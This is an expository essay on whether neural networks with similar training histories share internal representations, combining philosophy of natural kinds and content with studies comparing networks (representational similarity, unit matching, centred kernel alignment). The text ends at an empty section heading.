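# Whether artificial systems share representations when they have similar learning histories

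## What it means for two systems to share a representation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable numbers to turn one list of numbers into another. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, usually sets the adjustable numbers by working through examples. After training, the network has internal states that correspond fairly reliably to things in its input, such as one state for curved edges and another for fur. Researchers call these states representations. Two networks that do the same job might use the same representations or different ones, but it is not obvious how to tell which, or even what "same" should mean.

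Biologists determine whether a bat's wing and a human arm are versions of one structure by asking where both came from. In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2023), the philosopher Alexandria Boyle raised the possibility of similarly determining whether two artificial systems use the same kind of representation by asking whether they have similar learning histories. A learning history is whatever shaped the trained network, from the random numbers it started with to the examples it was trained on. The suggestion takes up a single sentence of Boyle's paper, but experiments on real networks can provide evidence about whether it is right.

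### A small image classifier

Take a network that sorts small grey photographs into cats and dogs. Each photograph is 28 pixels by 28, so it enters the network as 784 brightness values. Behind the input sits a middle layer of 100 units, and behind that are two output units, one for cat and one for dog. Every middle unit multiplies each brightness value by a number of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

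a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The multipliers w are the weights, with 78,400 between the pixels and the middle layer and another 200 between the middle layer and the outputs. The result a is the unit's activation for that photograph. The output units take weighted sums of the 100 activations, and the larger sum determines the classification. The weights are fixed after training, so only the activations change from one photograph to the next.

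Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs a few labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels using a formula called the training objective, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. A random-number generator determines the starting weights and the order of the photographs, and the number used to start the generator is called the seed. Training again with the same seed, code and data produces the same network, apart from small differences in how machines round. A different seed produces different weights, though the network may sort photographs just as well.

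The units in a network's middle layer have no natural order. If you swap unit 17 with unit 64, along with all their weights, the network gives exactly the same answer to every photograph. So there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one network to correspond to unit 17 in another, and anyone who claims that two networks share a representation first needs a rule for matching their parts.

If one middle unit is strongly active whenever a photograph contains fur, researchers would call that a feature. Often, though, no single unit represents fur on its own. One unit may be active for fur, grass and dark corners, while fur corresponds to a pattern of activity across thirty units. We can picture this pattern as a direction in a space with 100 axes, one for each middle unit.

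A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding directions of this sort. It is a second network, which takes the first network's activations as its input. For each photograph it converts the 100 activations, written together as h, into a longer list of numbers, perhaps 2,000 of them, f₁ to f₂₀₀₀, none of them negative and almost all of them zero. From that list it rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions (plus a constant, left out here):

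ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₂₀₀₀d₂₀₀₀

The autoencoder is trained to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₂₀₀₀). The first term penalizes differences between h and its reconstruction ĥ. The second penalizes using many features at once, and the researcher chooses λ to set how heavily. The directions d make up the dictionary, and each f gives the strength of one direction in one photograph. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the photographs for which its f is largest. If they all show fur, the researcher labels the feature "fur". Each autoencoder has its own training run and random seed, so when two networks yield different dictionaries, some of the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks.

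### Vehicle and content

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post offering interpretability researchers tools from the philosophy of cognitive science, points out that two well-known papers each use "feature" in two senses. Chris Olah and colleagues, writing in 2020 about circuits in vision networks, mostly use the word for parts of the network, joined by weights, but sometimes for things in the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, writing in 2022, usually use it for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally for a direction in the network's activation space.

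Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the representation is about. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the classifier, the vehicle is a unit's activation or a direction in activation space, and the content is fur. With this distinction, what a network represents and how it represents it become separate research questions, which may need different methods.

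Two classifiers can therefore share content but use different vehicles. Both may represent fur, for example, one with a single unit and the other with a pattern over thirty. The reverse is at least conceivable. If one copy of a classifier were connected to an ordinary camera and an identical copy to a heat-sensitive one, the same pattern of activations might occur in response to fur in the first and warm skin in the second. Boyle's phrase "the same kind of representation" could refer to vehicle, content or both. Most methods of comparison start from activations, so they directly establish that vehicles are similar, and a further argument is needed to show that contents are too.

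A reader's comment under the post points to another confusion, which the commenter considers worse. Some features are called features because of their statistics, others because of their effect on the whole computation. A sparse autoencoder finds the first kind. Finding a "fur" direction in the activations does not prove that the network uses it to tell cats from dogs. To show that, someone has to alter the direction and check whether the network's classifications change.

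Suppose a researcher finds that erasing the fur direction sharply reduces a classifier's accuracy on long-haired dogs. Strictly, that is a finding about one set of weights, but readers will take it as a finding about classifiers of that sort, and quite possibly about next year's version. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses this habit in research on large language models, where researchers try to find the internal structures behind a model's behaviour. It argues that the field has no coherent theory of which claims about one model carry over to others. If learning history were a good guide, researchers could use training records to judge whether a finding was likely to hold for other models, without repeating the experiment on each one.

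### Natural kinds

Boyle addresses a different topic, a type of dispute about nonhuman minds. Rats will free a trapped cagemate, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and researchers disagree about whether that is empathy. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that no human would have made, and people disagree about whether that was creative. Both sides have the same evidence, and they keep repeating the same arguments without settling the question. Boyle proposes treating such disputes as questions about natural kinds, such as whether the rat's capacity belongs to the same natural kind as ours.

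A natural kind is a category that corresponds to real structure in the world. The usual example is gold, as opposed to a category like "things currently on my desk". "Natural" here means "not arbitrary", so man-made things can belong to natural kinds. Boyle notes, for example, that a diamond made in a laboratory is still a diamond.

She takes the details from P. D. Magnus's *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* (2012). On his definition, a category is a natural kind for a given domain if it meets two conditions. A classification that includes the category must allow science to predict and explain what happens in that domain, and any classification that leaves it out must fail to do so. Without the second condition, one could add unicorns to a successful zoology and declare them a natural kind, because the zoology would still succeed. The second condition also excludes domains in which success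 is too easy. Magnus's example is planning a pleasant afternoon in San Diego, where many ways of dividing up the options would work. He concedes that the strict version is demanding, since there may be more than one good classification, and offers a graded version in which a category is natural to the extent that enquiry is less successful without it.

Slater, in a review of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*, finds the graded version hard to apply. It requires judging how well a whole science would have done without one of its categories, and he has no idea how to do that outside the easy cases. The problem is milder for neural networks, because researchers can predict a second network's behaviour on the assumption that its fur direction matches the first network's, predict it again without that assumption, and count the errors both times.

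Natural kinds are relative to a domain. Water, as Magnus says, is a natural kind for chemistry but not for cryptography. Boyle's example is the ABC island bears, which descend from crosses between polar bears and brown bears. A geneticist has reason to class them with polar bears because the two can produce fertile young together, while an ecologist has reason not to because they are brown and occupy a different place in their ecosystem. Neither is mistaken. Both began with the big white bears of the Arctic, which seemed to belong together, and arrived at two overlapping kinds. Researchers who begin with the same examples of "shared representation" could easily arrive at different kinds too.

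Boyle distinguishes several accounts of what holds the members of a kind together, and two of them matter here. The philosopher Richard Boyd described property-cluster kinds, whose members share a bundle of properties because a common underlying mechanism produces it. Boyle's example is chickenpox, in which blisters, fever and loss of appetite occur together because one virus causes them. In a historical kind, a shared past explains the bundle. Vertebrate forelimbs, for example, resemble one another because they all descend from the same ancestral structure. Boyle leaves open whether historical kinds are a special case of property-cluster kinds, and expects that cognitive science needs both.

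### Homology and analogy

Biologists call two traits homologous if they descend from one trait in a common ancestor. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous, even though they have different uses. Traits are analogous if they are alike but arose separately, usually under similar pressures, as the wings of birds and flies did. Two traits can be both, depending on how they are described. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs and analogous as wings, because their common ancestor had forelimbs but could not fly.

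Ruth Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999) gives the strictest account of why homology should matter to science. She holds that the members of a historical kind are alike because of their historical relations *to one another*. She names two such relations, which usually occur together. Either something like copying produced the members from one another or from the same models, or they all arose in, or in response to, the very same ongoing environment. Her main example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Every Valiant was built from literally the same plan, not from several identical plans, and by much the same machines and workers. So a mechanic who has seen the fenders rust on one ungaraged Valiant knows what to expect of the others. Interpretability researchers would like to be able to make the same kind of inference from one model to another.

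Millikan argues that two systems do not belong to the same kind just because they have the same function. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with strikingly similar motions but have quite different bones and muscles. Natural selection may explain why they all swim that way, but this gives no reason to expect them to be alike in other respects. She concludes that humans, Martians and robots would need separate psychologies, unless someone had copied the robots' design from the humans or the Martians. In a footnote she goes further and rejects kinds whose members merely have the same *type* of history. She argues that types of history shade into one another continuously, so such kinds would have no natural boundaries.

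### What Boyle suggested

Boyle mentions learning histories in a passage on how researchers settle comparative questions in practice. They first look for a similar cluster of functions. If they find one, they look for what might unify it, which can be a shared mechanism or a shared history. Boyle observes that people who assess artificial systems mostly look for a shared mechanism. For instance, they ask whether AlphaGo's tree search works enough like human imagination to count as creative. She adds that one might also ask about historical kinds in artificial systems. Her example is that two systems' having "a similar learning history" could show whether they operate with the same kind of representation.

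She does not say what belongs to a learning history, how similar two histories must be, or which systems she has in mind, and the rest of her argument does not depend on the example. It would be unfair to treat the remark as a theory she must defend, but it deserves a test because it clearly states an idea that many people would find plausible. For networks, one can compare the mechanisms directly by matching activations, and then check whether comparing the training records would have led to the same answer.

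Boyle also argues, more broadly, that the question of whether a rat has empathy has no single answer, because the right way to classify depends on what one is trying to predict or explain. Someone studying disorders of human empathy will look for shared biology. Someone tracing how empathy arose in the human lineage will care how closely two species are related. Someone asking why empathy evolves at all will group capacities that arose under similar pressures, even in unrelated species. Whether two networks share a representation must likewise depend on what one is trying to predict or explain.

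### Clue or ingredient

Similar learning histories could be evidence that two systems share a representation, or they could be part of what it means to share one, just as having the same parents is part of what it means to be siblings.

A commentary on the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi's work, *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*, argues that facts about how a concept develops can be evidence that someone has it without being part of what having it amounts to. Its example is a young child whose behaviour does not yet fully justify crediting her with the concept *animal*. She will almost certainly have a rich version of the concept soon, which is some reason to think she has a version now. The commentary also gives a test for whether outside factors help make a mental state what it is. They do if the state appears or disappears when only the surroundings or the past change and everything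 inside the head stays the same.

The test can be applied to the classifier by comparing two files with identical weights, one produced by training and the other typed in without any training. If history is only evidence of shared representation, the two networks share every representation despite their different histories. They may differ, even with identical weights, if history is part of what makes a state represent what it does. Some philosophers think that history fixes what a state is about, which makes the second answer more plausible than it may seem.

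Boyle's wording supports two readings. To *investigate* one thing by *asking* about another is to use the second as evidence about the first. But her example is meant to illustrate historical kinds, whose members belong to the kind because they share a past.

The two readings have to be tested differently. Similar histories are a useful clue only if they are more common among pairs of networks that share a representation than among pairs that don't. Suppose that 90 per cent of the sharing pairs had similar histories, and 30 per cent of the others did. Learning that a new pair had similar histories would then triple the odds that it shares a representation. If the two percentages were equal, the training records would not help to identify sharing pairs. Measuring activations can't refute the ingredient reading in this way, because that reading allows two networks with identical internals to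 have different kinds of representation. Magnus's test can still count against it. If grouping representations by their history never improves anyone's predictions or explanations, there is little reason to group them that way.

### One history or two

The word "similar" introduces a second ambiguity. Two networks may share part of their history because their weights derive from one earlier set of weights, which is common descent. Or they may have separate but similar histories because they started from different weights and were trained on similar data with a similar objective, which is parallel training. Homology in biology requires common descent, however similar two separate histories are. Boyle defines historical kinds by a *shared* evolutionary or developmental history, but her remark about artificial systems requires only a *similar* one. Read literally, that remark covers parallel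 training, which in biological terms produces analogy.

Millikan would object to this because it groups systems by type of history. But her account may still allow some separately trained systems to be grouped together, because the second of her two relations is exposure to the very same environment. Two classifiers trained on the same collection of photographs arguably stand in that relation, even if they had no starting weights in common, while two trained on different collections of similar photographs do not. So for her it should matter whether the training data were the same or only alike, and the phrase "similar learning histories" covers both cases.

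Millikan's doubts about analogy may also carry less weight for networks than for animals. Unrelated species in similar niches often have similar traits, but she regards these as occasional illuminating comparisons, not laws. She says that a species creates its niche as it evolves rather than responding to one that already exists, which is why houseflies are under no pressure to become clever. In ordinary training, however, researchers fix the data and the objective beforehand and can repeat the run many times, so they can count how often similar conditions produce similar representations.

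### The parts of a learning history

For a trained network the history has four parts.

- The starting weights. A second classifier can begin from the same random numbers as the first, from a fresh draw, or from the first one's finished weights.
- The data and their order. The photographs may be the same ones in the same sequence, the same ones reshuffled, or different ones of the same sort of animal.
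- The training objective. A network that has to name the animal and a network that has to fill in a missing corner of the picture may see identical photographs and come under different pressures.
- The architecture, meaning the number of units and the way they connect. It is not an event, so it sits oddly in a history. It belongs there as a limit on what any course of training could have produced: ten middle units cannot hold what a thousand can.

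Changing the random seed usually alters both the starting weights and the order of the training data, but not the photographs, the objective or the architecture.

These parts of a learning history may not combine into a single scale of similarity. It is hard to say, for example, whether two classifiers that differ only in their seed have more similar histories than two that began with identical weights but then saw different photographs, and Boyle doesn't say how to weight the parts. Her point about purposes suggests that the weighting should depend on what the comparison is for. An engineer who has erased the fur direction in one network, and wants to erase it in a second by reusing the same numbers, needs the vehicles to line up almost exactly, so shared starting weights could matter a great deal. For someone who only wants to know whether both networks will mistake a fox for a dog, the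 number of foxes in the photographs might matter more.

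## Colour-naming networks with different inputs and sizes

Philosophers were arguing about whether two networks could share a concept before anyone had a good way to measure it. From the late 1980s, Paul Churchland held that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, which has one axis for each unit. Inputs that produce similar activations are close together in that space, and Churchland took this closeness to be similarity of meaning. The view fits some facts about people. For example, they recognise a word more quickly just after seeing a related one, as they might if the two words had neighbouring positions.

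Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who named the view state-space semantics, attacked it in a 1992 book. Churchland can call two concepts similar if they have similar positions in the same space, but a network with 100 middle units and one with 80 have different spaces because they have different numbers of axes. Even when the numbers match, someone still has to say which axis in one network means the same as which axis in the other. This brings back the old problem of sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to help with.

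Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist, thought that networks could be compared without matching their axes. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), they proposed comparing how far apart each network places the same inputs, and they tried the method on networks that name colours. They returned to the subject in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000).

### Correlating distances

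Suppose network A has two middle units, and their activations are (0, 0) for a red sample, (1, 0) for an orange one and (0, 3) for a blue one. Network B has three middle units, and its activations for the same samples, in the same order, are (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 6). Network C has two middle units, and its activations are (0, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3). The method first lists the straight-line distance between every pair of points within each network.

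| Pair of samples | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| red and blue | 3 | 6 | 3.16 |
| orange and blue | 3.16 | 6.32 | 1 |

With m samples, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries. The next step is to correlate two of the lists:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two networks' distances for the same pair of samples, and ā and b̄ are the averages of the two lists. The result is 1 if plotting one list against the other gives a rising straight line, about 0 if the distances are unrelated, and negative if pairs that are far apart in one network tend to be close together in the other.

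B's distances are all twice A's, so the correlation between A and B is 1, even though B has an extra unit and no one has matched its units to A's. In an example this small, you could match them by eye, pairing A's first unit with B's second and A's second with B's third. But if you rotated B's points by 45 degrees around the red one, in the plane of B's second and third units, both units would change for orange and for blue, and the pairing would no longer work. The distances, and therefore the correlation, would stay the same.

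The correlation between A and C is −0.5, even though their three points form the same triangle, with sides of 1, 3 and 3.16. The colours sit at different corners, with orange close to red in A and close to blue in C. The method therefore relies on labels as well as shape, and the experimenter has to label each point with the sample that produced it.

Neuroscientists now use the same idea, which they call representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008) for comparing brain recordings with computer models. They faced a version of Fodor and Lepore's problem, because it is hard to say which unit of a model corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of brain. In machine learning, a related measure called centred kernel alignment has become standard, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*.

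### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell used a database of 627 colour samples, each red, yellow, green, blue or purple. An instrument had measured each sample at 61 wavelengths across the visible spectrum. For their first experiment, they kept 12 of the 61 readings for each sample and prepared four versions of the input, which they compared to the sense organs of different species.

- In the "real" version, each sample was 12 decimal numbers between 0 and 1.
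- In the binary version, each reading became an eight-digit binary number, which made 96 inputs of 0 or 1.
- In the Gaussian version, each reading was spread over five inputs, and the inputs nearest to its value were the most active.
- In the sequential version there were no readings at all. The network received the sample's number in the database, from 001 to 627, with one input for each digit.

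The sequential version is more workable than it looks, because a sample's number carries a good deal of information about its colour. The database listed its 115 reds first, then its 120 yellows, and so on.

For each version, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting weights. Every network had three middle units and five output units, one for each colour name. They trained the networks on 523 samples and used the other 104 to decide when to stop. Then they ran all 627 samples through each network and recorded the activations of the middle units. They measured the distance between every pair of activations, which gave 196,251 distances per network, and correlated these distances across networks.

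Networks trained on the same version of the input had correlations above 0.87 with one another. Correlations among networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian versions were above 0.8, and their correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

The 0.8 correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the four input encodings were rather similar. When Laakso and Cottrell applied their measure to the inputs, the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. They had expected much lower figures. Only the sequential encoding was very different from the rest.

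In a second experiment, they varied the number of middle units from one to ten, using the sequential version and a real version with all 61 readings. They also shuffled the samples on every pass through the data. Networks with one or two middle units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation was 0.934 for each version of the input. Ten more networks for each version, all with five middle units and different starting weights, gave averages of 0.929 and 0.944. The average correlation between the middle layers and their inputs was only 0.232 for the real version and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the middle layers were not simply copying their inputs.

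However, the correlation between the real networks and the sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which is plausible because they stopped much sooner than in the first experiment. But they do not report a longer run to test this explanation, and the low correlation fits poorly with their conclusion that individuals with different sense organs may represent the world in similar ways. Most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from the first experiment and from inputs that were already similar.

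None of these networks derived its weights from another, so this is parallel training and not common descent. They all had the same samples, colour names and kind of objective. That was enough to produce very similar geometry despite different starting weights and numbers of units, at least when the form of the input was also the same. The similarity fell where the form of the input differed most. This fits the idea that similar learning histories are a clue to similar vehicles, though the evidence comes from a single easy task and one very odd kind of input.

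It is also unclear which part of the learning history made the networks' representations similar. Two networks with ten middle units each could both group the samples of each colour into a tight cluster and space the five clusters evenly. Distances within a colour would then be close to zero and distances between colours would all be about the same, so the correlation between the two networks would be nearly 1. But this would show only that both had learned which samples go under which name, which the training objective required anyway. Laakso and Cottrell did not train the obvious control, a network that learns different names for the same samples.

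### Whether the points are about the same thing

Churchland adopted the method at once. In a 1998 reply to his critics, he called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to the challenge, because their measure could be used to compare networks that differed in wiring, sensory input and number of neurons. He argued that if two networks' points form the same shape, it does not matter how many further dimensions surround that shape in either network.

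Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had answered the wrong question. They think he conflates two kinds of space. In a neural space, each axis is a neuron, and a position on the axis is how active the neuron is. In a semantic space, each axis is a property, such as being heavy or light, and a position on it is part of what someone believes about a thing. Fodor and Lepore had wanted to know how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts. Laakso and Cottrell offer a way to say that creatures with different numbers of neurons are in similar brain states. To use this as an answer, Churchland would need an argument that similar brain states have similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore say he gives none.

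If a sequential network were trained for longer, its distances might come to match those in a real network perfectly. Even then, if the database were renumbered at random, the sequential network would misname most of the samples, while the real network, which never received the numbers, would answer exactly as before. The real network responds to light and the sequential network to a position in a list, so their contents arguably differ even though the geometry is the same. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a related warning about comparisons between deep networks and primate vision. They argue that contradictory findings could arise because researchers draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism from similarity scores.

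Fodor and Lepore's own counterexample is less convincing. Suppose your concept of a rock involves only hardness, colour and weight. Mine places rocks in the same position on those three axes, but I also have an axis for how animate things are, and I think rocks are livelier than turtles. Your space fits inside mine, yet our concepts of a rock are surely not very similar. This counts against the claim that fitting one space inside another preserves content. But Laakso and Cottrell compare all the distances, and if the test items included some turtles, my strange belief would change the distance between rocks and turtles in my space and lower the correlation.

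A lower correlation is hard to interpret. Suppose a network D places red and blue where A does, at (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), but places orange at (1, 0, 3). Its third unit is active for orange because D has also learned that "orange" is the name of a fruit. The distances between the colours are now 3.16, 3 and 4.36, and the correlation with A drops from 1 to 0.46. A and D might have different concepts of orange, or the same concept and different background information about it. The correlation would be 0.46 in either case, so it can't be used to decide between them. Fodor and Lepore give the example of two people, one who knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and one who has never heard of Guadalajara. They see no principled way to say how many such differences two people can have and still share the concept of Nebraska.

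Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, traces the problem of collateral information to the possibility that different individuals have quite unrelated histories. He argues that a defender of Churchland cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to answer it. The design of the experiments supports him, because every network learned the same five names for the same samples. None had background information about colours that the others lacked. The simulations vary the networks' input encodings and sizes, whereas the challenge concerns differences in background information.

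He had raised another difficulty in his doctoral thesis, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (1999), which argued that this kind of similarity leaves room for more than one translation between the same two networks. For example, if two networks each place three colours at equal distances from one another, matching red with blue fits as perfectly as matching red with red. In practice the experimenter rules out the bad match by tracking which sample produced which point. But that information is about what the network was shown, and the distances do not include it.

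Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity, even if measured well, could replace sameness of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is a lot like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning. The problem matters less for researchers predicting whether a finding about one network will hold for another, because an imperfect match can still support fairly good predictions.

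### Clusters as vehicles

The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that both sides were unclear about which states of a network have content. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007) he proposes a way to identify these states, the vehicles of content, which he had worked out in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). He says many people assume that each unit stands for a property and that a pattern of activations stands for a combination of those properties. On that assumption, adding or removing one unit changes the content of every pattern, and networks with different weights will rarely share any contents.

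Shea proposes that the vehicles are clusters in activation space. A cluster is a group of points, produced by correctly classified training samples, that lie close to one another and relatively far from the rest. Two networks can have the same clusters even if they differ in their weights and number of units. Closeness matters because nearby points send similar signals to the next layer, whatever the weights are. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) say that calling brain activity a representation implies that later neurons use it in a way that contributes to behaviour, and Shea's clusters seem able to meet a similar requirement in networks.

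His main argument for attributing content to clusters is that trained networks often correctly classify samples they were not trained on. The new samples tend to fall into existing clusters. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this success had no explanation, and he argues that the explanation must mention a property that the new samples share with the old ones. He takes a cluster's content to be the property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the task. If a new sample falls into the cluster without having that property, the network has misrepresented it.

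The property does not have to be one that the labels name. One of Shea's examples is the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman's 1990 network, which learned to predict the next word in a collection of sentences. It received each word only as a binary code, but its middle layer grouped the nouns apart from the verbs and, among the nouns, the animate apart from the inanimate. Shea thinks the colour networks' clusters were less interesting, and were probably just rough approximations of the five colours the networks had to name.

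Shea's proposal makes the problem about background information much less serious, because it makes a cluster's content depend on what its samples have in common and not on its distance from other clusters. Network D could share a representation of orange with network A even though D has extra information about fruit. If each point in the earlier example stood for a tight cluster of samples of one colour, A and C would share all three of their representations, even though the correlation between them is −0.5. So a low correlation would not prove that two networks lack a common representation, though a high one might still be good evidence that they have the same clusters.

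Shea accepts that the circumstances in which a network developed partly determine what its states represent, and he says that giving up this claim would weaken the case for ascribing content to them at all. His account also seems to lead to a different conclusion about the sequential networks. If the same red samples produced clusters in a real network and a sequential one, both clusters would represent red, even though only the real network received information about light.

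## Networks that differ only in their random starting weights

After Laakso and Cottrell, researchers asked the same question about much larger networks, mostly by training one architecture several times on the same data with different random seeds. Of the forms of parallel training, this one gives networks the most similar learning histories. If similar histories are a good clue to shared representations, these networks should share them.

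### Relabelling the units

Reordering a network's middle units, along with their weights, does not change what it computes. Ten units have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders. For the 100 middle units of the cat and dog classifier, the number of orders has 158 digits.

Training does not favour any of these orders. The random-number generator draws every middle unit's starting weights in the same way, so each unit is equally likely to end up detecting fur. If two ten-unit networks learned exactly the same ten features, on average only one feature would be in the same position in both. Anyone who compared the networks unit by unit would think they had almost nothing in common.

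### Matching single units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried to reorder one network's units to match another's as closely as possible. They trained four networks from different starting weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using an architecture similar to AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. The four networks classified between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation photographs correctly.

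The first five layers of these networks are convolutional, so each unit applies one small filter at every position in the picture. Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activations on the validation photographs. They then correlated each unit in one network with each unit in the same layer of another, and used two methods to pair them. The first matched each unit with its most correlated partner, allowing several units to share a partner. The second gave every unit a different partner and maximized the total correlation.

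In the first layer, the pairs' correlations ranged from about 0.3 to close to 1. Strongly correlated pairs were much rarer in the deeper layers.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A unit can lack a close match even when the other network detects the same things. For example, if one network uses six units to cover the various kinds of human face and the other uses five, a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. To allow for this, Li and colleagues tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty for using many of them. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, where a prediction needed on average 4.7 and 2.5 units. In the other three layers it worked poorly even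 without the penalty. They did not know why, but suggested that the representations might really differ or that the fitting procedure might have found a bad solution.

Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. Repeating the pairing with mutual information, which can detect them, left seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

Many individual units in the early layers had close one-to-one matches across the networks, but few in the fourth layer did, even though the networks' learning histories were equally similar for both. So even when two networks differ only in their seed, you need to know which layer a unit is in to tell whether it has a match in the other network.

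### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared groups of units rather than single units. They reasoned that the next layer receives only weighted sums of activations, so two groups that can produce the same weighted sums can pass on the same information, even if they divide it differently among their units.

Under one definition, a group of units in one network matches a group in the other if each unit can be rebuilt, within some tolerance, from a weighted sum of the units in the opposite group. The algorithm for finding the largest match starts with all the units in both layers and deletes any that fail this test. Each deletion leaves fewer units from which to rebuild the others, so the algorithm repeats the test until every remaining unit passes. The similarity of the two layers is the fraction of units that remain.

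Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds for each experiment, using two standard families of image classifier, VGG and ResNet. Similarity between the networks was very low in most convolutional layers, and close to zero in those of the deeper networks. It was higher near the input and often near the output. They did not find this very impressive, since the networks receive the same pictures and, if accurate, must give nearly the same answers. Even in these layers, they found almost no matches between single units or small groups of units.

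They ended by asking whether the networks had really learned different representations or whether the measure was a bad one. The measure is strict. Suppose the other network's units can account for 80 per cent of a unit's squared activations. The part left over is √0.2, or about 0.45, of the length of the unit's list of activations, so the unit adds nothing to the score at any tolerance below 0.45. The measure also gives a unit with very weak activations as much weight as one with very strong activations. Two layers can therefore have a lot in common and still have a similarity of zero.

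### Scoring a whole layer

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, went back to comparing relations between inputs, as Laakso and Cottrell had done with distances. They introduced centred kernel alignment, or CKA, into the study of neural networks. In its usual, linear form, it compares two tables of activations, X and Y. Each row is one photograph and each column is one unit. The first step is to centre the activations by subtracting each unit's average. Then

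CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ × ‖Y′Y‖)

The table Y′X has one entry for each pairing of a unit in Y with a unit in X. Each entry is the product of the two units' activations, summed over all the photographs. X′X and Y′Y hold the same sums for pairs of units within a single network. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose network X has two units, with activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four photographs. Each unit's average is already zero. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees gives network Y, whose activations are (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The four entries in Y′X are each 1.41 or −1.41, and their squares add up to 8. X′X has entries of 2, 0, 0 and 2, so its norm is √8, and Y′Y is the same. The score is 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1.

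But no unit in X correlates above 0.71 with any unit in Y. As with the rotated colour points, someone matching units one by one would miss that the two arrangements are identical.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the similarity measure CKA on ten convolutional networks trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For every layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They argued that a working measure should match layers in the same position. They found the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time with CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression (which predicts one layer's activations from the other's), and at most 15.1 per cent with several measures based on canonical correlation, an older statistical method.

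This test is partly circular, because it treats similarity between corresponding layers as a requirement for a good measure. Still, a measure can pass only if corresponding layers share something that other layers lack, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each seed produces a completely different network. The result is weaker evidence of how much they share, since the corresponding layer only has to score higher than the others.

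Testing whether similar histories are responsible also requires comparing networks whose histories are less similar. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 classes. The networks were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. Trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. The CIFAR comparison comes close to the control that Laakso and Cottrell lacked, a network that learns different names for the same samples. It suggests that early layers depend mainly on what pictures are like in general, while later layers depend more on the particular photographs and labels.

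Wider networks, with more units in each layer, were also more similar across seeds, and their similarity scores approached 1 as the width increased. Two wide networks are therefore more likely to have similar representations than two narrow ones, even if both pairs have equally similar learning histories. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes a 2018 study in which networks that generalised well were more alike across starting weights than networks that had overfitted, that is, fitted their training examples too closely.

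### How the score can mislead

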